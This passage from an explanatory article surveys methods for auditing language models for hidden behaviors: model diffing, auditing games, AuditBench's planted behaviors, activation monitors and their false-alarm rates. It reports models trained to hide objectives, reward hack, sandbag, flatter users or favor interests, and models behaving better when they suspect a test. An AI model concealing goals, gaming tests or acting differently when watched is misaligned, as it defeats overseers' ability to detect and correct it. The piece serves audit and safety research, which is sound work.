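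So anyone who wants to hide what a model learned can dilute the training data with web text, which takes a little more computation and perhaps weakens the training's effect. Developers with nothing to hide also dilute their data, because they want an assistant that can do many things. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, they found little or no readable trace of the chat training. Three models adapted to broad areas such as food and biomedical images fell in between, with a faint trace that still helped the agent.

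The method also requires an earlier model, though not necessarily the immediate predecessor. In tests with five false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, even though the fine-tuned model had also been through all the chat training. Someone auditing a modified open-weight model can therefore often download a suitable starting point. An outsider auditing a commercial model usually has neither version, and a company that trains on a behavior from the start of pretraining has no earlier version without that behavior to share.

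### Games with a planted secret

Without an earlier model, an auditor has to work from the finished one. Researchers use auditing games to test whether this is possible. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often an audit would succeed, and nobody who knows the answer can repeat the test.

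Some behaviors are harder to catch, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a game in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging.

An investigator with the training data could search it for anything suspicious, so a fairer test of the finished model withholds the data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model could succeed without its training data. These agents had a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences, and they did better than agents without the tool.

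The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. It's a bit like one person describing a face over the phone while another draws it. If the drawing is accurate, the description must have contained the important features.

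Two people who played this game for long enough might develop a private code, and the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and they checked important findings with other methods. The tool doesn't need an earlier version of the model, but it needs the model's weights and enough computation to train two more models of the same size.

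### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AuditBench replaces the single game with 56 models that anyone can test repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, trained each model, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

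The researchers taught each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 documents describing the behavior, written as reports on an imaginary AI model, and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more robust method.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

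| Help the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model prepared a varied set of inputs and the agent read the results. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

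Having a model write the user's messages works because training on conversations also teaches it something about who takes part in them. The model that favored Anthropic staff produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue about the training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts against the models with milder concealment training. It rarely found the bias through ordinary chat alone.

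Reading the model's internals gave mixed results. Tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession, and they slightly lowered the success rate on models given the more robust kind. None of these tools compared the model with an earlier version, so AuditBench doesn't show how well diffing would have worked.

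Sometimes the tool found the right evidence and the agent misunderstood it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into recognizable themes, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles instead. Steering toward honesty, by contrast, produced false evidence. Models confessed to misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating it.

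Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than those trained on conversations. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more robustly trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the kind of data, since documents describe the behavior in words. But the documents also outnumbered the conversations demonstrating the behavior by more than 13 to one, and only those conversations were diluted with ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues found that a smaller dataset and dilution each make it harder to tell what a model was trained on. AuditBench didn't vary the number of examples separately, so its results can't show how much dataset size contributed.

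Repeating an audit that has a 22 percent success rate helps less than it would if every attempt were independent. In that case, 16 attempts would find the behavior 98 percent of the time. In practice, the agent with ordinary chat found one behavior, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts and hardly ever found some others. After 16 attempts, the auditor would also have 160 guesses and no list of the actual behaviors to check them against.

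Real models could be even harder to audit, because the behaviors in AuditBench came from narrow training with a single purpose, while an unwanted behavior in a commercial model may emerge gradually from many sources. Minder and colleagues make the same criticism of the models they tested, and advise researchers to mix as much unrelated data into the training as they can without losing the behavior.

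### When a model suspects a test

Most of these methods involve talking to the model, and a model that suspects an audit may behave better than usual. AISI ran a series of alignment tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. But suppose a model misbehaved in a tenth of the conversations where it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of testers' conversations, they would see it misbehave in one conversation in 250, while users whose conversations raised no suspicion would see it misbehave in one in ten.

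Developers are trying to make their tests more convincing. Petri turns short instructions into long simulated conversations. Its second version, released in January 2026, makes the scenarios more realistic and adds 70 new ones, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. That month Anthropic also reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that sabotages it only when nobody seems to be watching would be a harder test.

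A model's internal activity can indicate that it believes it is being tested, even when its answers don't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases in translated activity during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who sees this sign can at least give a good result less weight.

Model diffing avoids much of the problem of models behaving better when there are signs of an audit. In its first steps, the model only processes the opening words of unrelated web pages, which contain no such signs and give it no occasion to behave well. Signs of an audit could still affect its answers once the agent starts asking questions.

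The model's written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

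### Monitors that read internal activity

These changes have made it more urgent to monitor what happens inside a model while people are using it. This is the first reason Lindsey gives for why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going well, and these translations are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production. A team at Google DeepMind announced a similar move toward practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

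OpenAI also monitors its models' internal activity. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system OpenAI uses to monitor how its models behave inside the company. A probe is a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in a model's activity. The next layers are a model that reviews the conversation, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a person.

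Anthropic's team doesn't consider its own monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when nearly all conversations are harmless. If ten conversations in a million are dangerous, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Those alarms are useful for deciding which conversations to examine more closely, but a company that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly be blocking innocent users.

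These monitors also help after an incident. Lindsey says investigations of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on real systems, often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" and what in its context drove the decision. An investigator can begin to answer both questions without examining the training data.

### What a few examples change

Diffing and attribution have nearly opposite weaknesses. If a model was trained on 40,000 interchangeable documents about cake, attribution is almost hopeless, but diffing is ideal because the shared subject creates the trace. If a behavior came from only twenty examples, the trace may be too faint to read, but an auditor who has the examples can retrain the model leaving out each one in turn, all within a day. If the auditor doesn't have them, both methods may fail.

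If the examples were only in a prompt, diffing two copies of the model finds nothing, because the weights haven't changed. The same goes for an agent whose bad habit comes from its saved notes. An auditor could run the model with and without the notes on unrelated text and subtract the activity in the same way, but only if they have the notes. This might work, because Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt about loving an animal acts mostly like a fixed direction added to the model's activity.

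How easily testers can find a behavior depends more on how often it appears than on how many training examples taught it. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, whether the model learned it from five examples or five million. Having few examples makes testing harder mainly when they teach a behavior that only a rare phrase or situation triggers, because a tester who doesn't have the examples doesn't know what to try. Getting the model to write the user's messages might give the tester a clue, but only if the model learned enough about the examples to imitate them. AuditBench tested this method with thousands of conversations per behavior, so it may not work with twenty.

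Internal monitors could work comparatively well when a few examples bring out something the model already had. Researchers can look for a known character or tendency in advance and then watch for it, whatever triggers it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw a hint of this in the feature linked to morally dubious characters, which responded even when the model was trained on too little bad advice for the effect to show in its answers. A behavior learned from scratch from a few examples would be harder to catch, because nobody would have built a probe for it.
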